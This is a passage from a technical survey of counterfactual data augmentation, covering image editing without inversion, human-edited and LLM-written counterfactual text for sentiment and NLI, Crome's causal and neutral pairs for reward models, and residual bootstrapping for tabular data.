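Many recent methods run a large, ready-made generator backwards, which is called inversion, and treat the result as abduction. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that abduction infers the noise of a particular causal model, whereas inversion finds any internal state from which a generator reproduces the image. The two coincide only if the generator was trained as part of the causal model. Otherwise, inversion is not guaranteed to give the right counterfactual and may not be needed.

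Their alternative still computes the new attributes with a causal graph, but it changes the image using an existing editing method called FlowEdit. The generator is a flow model, which predicts the direction in which to move a noisy image at each step. FlowEdit adds the same random noise to the original image and to the current edited version, asks the generator for both directions, and moves the edited version by the difference:

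change = direction with new attributes − direction with old attributes

At each step, the method averages over several random draws of noise. If no attribute changes, the difference is zero at every step, so the generator's internal version of the image stays exactly the same. Inversion followed by regeneration does not guarantee this, because small errors accumulate in both directions.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared the two methods with the same generator on 273 brain scans, increasing ventricular volume to a high value. The perceptual distance in the last row is 0 for identical images.

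| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Unstable results | 15 | 0 |
| Distance from the original after making and undoing the change | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Avoiding inversion is better for keeping the rest of the scan intact. But scans edited without it show, on average, less than half of the requested change in volume, so an augmented dataset that records the requested volume would be wrong for most of them. Measuring the volume again in each edited scan would be safer.

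The advantage of inversion also depends on the generator. With a ready-made version of Stable Diffusion 3, inversion was much better than the method without it at making people bald, perhaps because baldness is rare in the generator's training data. With a smaller generator that Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained from scratch on celebrity faces, the method without inversion worked better for all four attributes they tested.

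The smaller generator failed differently: for many requests, it produced nearly the same face whoever was in the original photograph. The effectiveness and similarity scores didn't reveal this, because the faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals as genuine counterfactuals would be. In a training set, these images would add many near-copies of one face, but the averaging argument requires a different person for each original.

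## The same interventions on text and tables

In a film review, the sentiment is the causal factor Z0. The genre is a non-causal factor Z1, which predicts the sentiment if, for example, reviewers tend to dislike horror films. In the phrase "a dull horror film", replacing "dull" with "gripping" intervenes on Z0 and flips the label, while replacing "horror film" with "romance" intervenes on Z1 and keeps the label.

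A person can change the opinion or the genre in a review by rewriting a few words. As with images, the edit matches an intervention only if the result is what the reviewer would have written with the other opinion, or about the other genre.

### Human edits that flip the label

The early work on this idea, from 2019 to 2021, relied on human editors. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers $0.65 per text to revise about 2,400 film reviews. The workers had to edit each review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and its rating from 3 stars to 8.

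Suppose 80% of the original horror reviews are negative. The revised versions are still about horror films, but 80% of them are positive, so half of the combined horror reviews are negative and genre no longer predicts sentiment. This is like turning every red 1 into a red 7. The correlation is reversed in the revised reviews alone, so a classifier trained on only the original or only the revised reviews should do badly on the other set. The table gives accuracy for a linear classifier that uses word frequencies (an SVM) and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

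| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Models trained on the combined set also beat those trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons on product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. But BERT distinguished original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so a classifier could still partly rely on genre together with the text's origin, as it could with generated images.

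Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the standard dataset, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis reaches 69% accuracy, partly because annotators often wrote contradictions with words like "nobody". When editors revised only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the edited pairs did no better than chance.

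### A causal account of the edits

A year later, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed a graph for the method. Let x1 be the sentiment words, x2 the genre words and z a hidden confounder. With all coefficients set to 1, their linear model is

x1 := z + u1

x2 := z + u2

y := x1 + u_y

Regression gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of 0, so confounding alone does not make the model use genre. It starts to do so when it observes x1 imperfectly. If all the noise terms have variance 1 and the measurement error in x1 has variance v, the weights are

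x1: 3/(3 + 2v)

x2: v/(3 + 2v)

With v = 1, the weights on x1 and x2 are 0.6 and 0.2, and with v = 3 both are 1/3. If x1 is set independently of z, the weight on x2 is 0 whatever v is. A review's words are recorded without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfectly learned features have an effect similar to measurement error.

They also consider a graph in which the reviewer's opinion causes the sentiment words. In that graph, the edit intervenes on the label, and the editor simulates the review that would have followed from the new label. Under both interpretations, the edit removes the connection between genre and label.

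The model predicts that noise in the causal words will make a classifier rely more on the non-causal words and do worse on new kinds of text. It predicts that noise in the non-causal words will do less harm on such text. To test this, the researchers retrained the classifiers on text in which random words replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

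| Words replaced in training | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results on Yelp fit the prediction, especially since the unedited words usually make up most of a review. But BERT lost 13.6 points when those words became noise, so they also contained something useful. The pattern did not appear when an attention or gradient method chose the words instead of human editors.

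Automatic rewriting was poor at the time. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% with human edits, 80.0% with the same number of unedited reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with edits from four automatic methods.

### Edits that miss some causal features

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), however, found that edited pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, the premise is that a lady's two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that "the two children" are eating something. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both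 labels, just as a spurious word would, and the model learns to ignore it.

They formalise this in a linear model with causal features r and spurious features s, whose averages depend on the label. A complete edit moves all of r to the other class's average, and the trained model gives s no weight. An incomplete edit moves only part of r, so the trained model ignores the rest of r as well as s.

Let m be the edited part's share of the causal signal. If causal and spurious signals are equally strong and all variances are 1, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is

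no augmentation: 1/6

incomplete edits: (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

Incomplete edits are therefore worse than no edits when m is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.767, which is higher than their stated assumptions imply, but they are right that narrow edits can backfire.

Their experiments show the same effect. Compared with training on ordinary SNLI pairs, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the number of examples fixed, training on more kinds of edits improved accuracy on a different dataset.

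The editors also often created contradictions by adding "not" or "no", which strengthened an existing link between negation and the contradiction label. On test pairs where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. In the graph, this habit adds a new arrow from the intended label to a non-causal word.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models now write such edits cheaply, but the edits don't always change the label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label counterfactuals written by five models. For sentiment, only 42% to 73% of the texts had the intended new label, depending on the model and prompting method. Training a classifier on the rest with flipped labels would teach it wrong answers.

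Using another model to check the labels only partly solves this. Even the best judge model's flip rates differed from people's by about 23 points on average. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset were usually the most accurate on ordinary texts but agreed poorly with people on the edited ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs human oversight.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a classifier to check each candidate text. If the classifier's prediction hasn't changed, the language model revises the text using feedback. On news topics, this raised the share of changed predictions for one model from 16.4% with a single simple prompt to 73.2%, but similarity to the original texts fell from 0.86 to 0.54.

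Training on the results improved accuracy on both original and human-edited test sets. But the method has no counterpart to the teacher in Bender and colleagues' correction loop for images, so if a classifier relies on genre, replacing "horror" with "romance" could count as a successful flip. *SALAD* (2025) has a related weakness. It treats a class of words, such as adjectives, as causal if accuracy falls enough without it, but this drop shows that the classifier uses those words, not that they determine the label.

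A more targeted method starts from a known shortcut. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for phrases in SNLI hypotheses that nearly determined the label, such as "Nobody is", which always appeared with the label "contradiction". A language model rewrote the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis alone, and other model calls had to approve the result unanimously. In the resulting pairs, each phrase appears with its old label only half the time.

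The classifier then trained on these pairs and an equal number of ordinary pairs, resampled in every pass. The share of test pairs it classified correctly in both original and rewritten form rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same pipeline produced the training and test rewrites, so the gain may be smaller on texts by other writers.

### Crome: causal and neutral pairs for reward models

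Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method called Crome for reducing this. Its graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Crome adds two kinds of pairs:

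- In a causal pair, a language model makes one attribute of an answer better or worse, for example by introducing a factual error. The better version gets the "preferred" label. This approximates an intervention on one causal factor.
- In a neutral pair, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie", whatever the differences in length or style.

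If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the losses are

preferred pair: −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the better answer's score minus the other's

tied pair: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The second loss is smallest when Δ = 0, so it pushes the two scores together.

Neutral pairs place two existing answers under an unrelated question, so spurious attributes vary without anyone editing them. In the graph, this is an intervention on the question, and it makes the answers' quality irrelevant. Rewriting an answer's style could also vary these attributes, but changing one attribute tends to change others. Shortening an answer, for example, can remove facts, so the two versions no longer deserve a tie. Making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer, so a causal pair alone could teach the model to reward length. Putting the same two answers under an unrelated question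 keeps the difference in length but removes the reason to prefer either.

A reward model could still satisfy these ties by ignoring length only in irrelevant answers. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, and such effects are one of the problems the neutral pairs are supposed to solve.

The table gives the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether they pick the better answer. These models are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier augmentation method.

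| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, and Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat questions in three of the six cases. On reWordBench, which alters inputs without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. This is better evidence that Crome relies less on style, since it never trained on those changes.

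Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the synthetic answers, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B generated them instead, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

### Resampling residuals in a table

In a table of numbers, each column can be a variable in the graph, so the generating equations can be estimated directly. Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, use this to create new rows. Consider an invented field trial in which fertiliser A affects plant size B, and plant size affects the harvest C:

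B := 2A + N_B

C := B + N_C

A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value predicted from its direct causes. Regression on these four rows recovers the two equations exactly:

| Row | A | B | C | Residual of B | Residual of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 | +1 |

The algorithm then makes a new row as follows:

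1. Draw A from its column, for example 3 from row 4.
2. Draw a residual for B, for example +1 from row 1, and compute B = 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.
3. Draw a residual for C, for example +1 from row 4, and compute C = 7 + 1 = 8.

The row (3, 7, 8) is new. Continuing in this way gives eight equally likely rows: the original four, plus (1, 3, 2), (1, 1, 2), (3, 7, 8) and (3, 5, 4). In the original table, A and B together determine C exactly, and a flexible model could memorise this coincidence. In the eight rows, C is equally likely to be one above or one below B, whatever A is, as the graph implies.

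This method uses the graph to estimate the observed distribution more precisely. It is not an intervention, because every arrow remains and large plants still come mostly from fields with more fertiliser. Among the eight rows, those with B = 5 all have A = 3. Under do(B = 5), A would be 1 or 3 with equal probability, because setting the plant size gives no information about the fertiliser. Gajewski and colleagues distinguish the method from the similarly named "causal bootstrapping", which resamples from interventional distributions.

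The method requires the correct graph, noise that is additive and independent for each variable, and no hidden confounders. If better soil increased both the fertiliser dose and the harvest, C's residual would be related to A. Shuffling the residual would destroy that relationship, but the fitted effect of B would still include some of the soil's effect. The new rows would then match neither the observed data nor an intervention.

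For linear models with Gaussian noise, Gajewski and colleagues prove that using the graph lowers the expected prediction error by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of rows, so the benefit matters mainly for small datasets. They tested this on the Causal Chamber, an apparatus of lights and sensors with a known causal graph. With 100 rows, their method had the lowest average error of the methods tested.

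The results were mixed when an algorithm had to learn the graph. The table gives mean squared error, again with 100 rows. TabDDPM is a diffusion model for tables.

| Dataset | Original rows | Residual bootstrapping | TabDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Chamber | 0.422 | 0.383 | 0.483 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 0.998 | 0.766 | 0.545 |
| White wine | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.757 |
| Red wine | 0.587 | 0.635 | 0.586 |
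| Boston housing | 0.364 | 0.457 | 0.371 |

The last two columns come from models trained only on synthetic rows, which is a harder test than adding those rows to the originals. Training on the original rows worked better than residual bootstrapping on three of the five datasets.

### Keeping each row's own residual

Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, keep each residual with its row. Their example is a house that sold for more than expected because of a bidding war. Changing the garage's finish changes the expected price, but the bidding war would probably have added the same amount. The method

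1. trains a model ĝ to predict the outcome y from the features x, and computes each row's residual, z = y − ĝ(x);
2. selects features that appear unrelated to the residuals;
3. changes those features by a random percentage to get x′, and sets y′ := ĝ(x′) + z;
4. retrains on the old and new rows, but only if cross-validation shows a significant improvement.

In row 1 of the field trial, C's residual is +1, so raising B from 3 to 3.6 raises C from 4 to 4.6. Reusing the residual is the abduction step of a counterfactual. Other features stay fixed even if they are downstream of the change, so more fertiliser would not change the recorded plant size.

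Across nine datasets, the method reduced mean squared error by an average of 22.9% for neural networks and 6.4% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In a separate comparison with other augmentation methods, its average gain for XGBoost was only about 3%, but several of the other methods more than doubled the error on some datasets.

With linear regression, the augmentation never passed the cross-validation test. This is expected, because a least-squares line's residuals are uncorrelated with the features, and random scaling doesn't change that on average. The same line therefore fits the new rows best, and they add no information. Neural networks may gain because the extra rows smooth their predictions.

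The new rows are true counterfactuals only if there is no hidden confounding. Mohebbi and colleagues write that a confounder would make the residual depend on the changed feature, and their filters are meant to detect that dependence. But confounding can instead bias the fitted model and leave no such dependence in the residual. In the earlier regression example with features X1 and X2, a hidden confounder gave X2 a weight of 1/2 although X2 had no effect on Y. If the variables are Gaussian, the residual is still independent of both features.

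X2 would therefore pass the filters. Raising X2 by 2 would raise the new label by 1, but the same intervention in the real world would leave Y unchanged. The augmented rows would repeat the spurious relationship instead of removing it.
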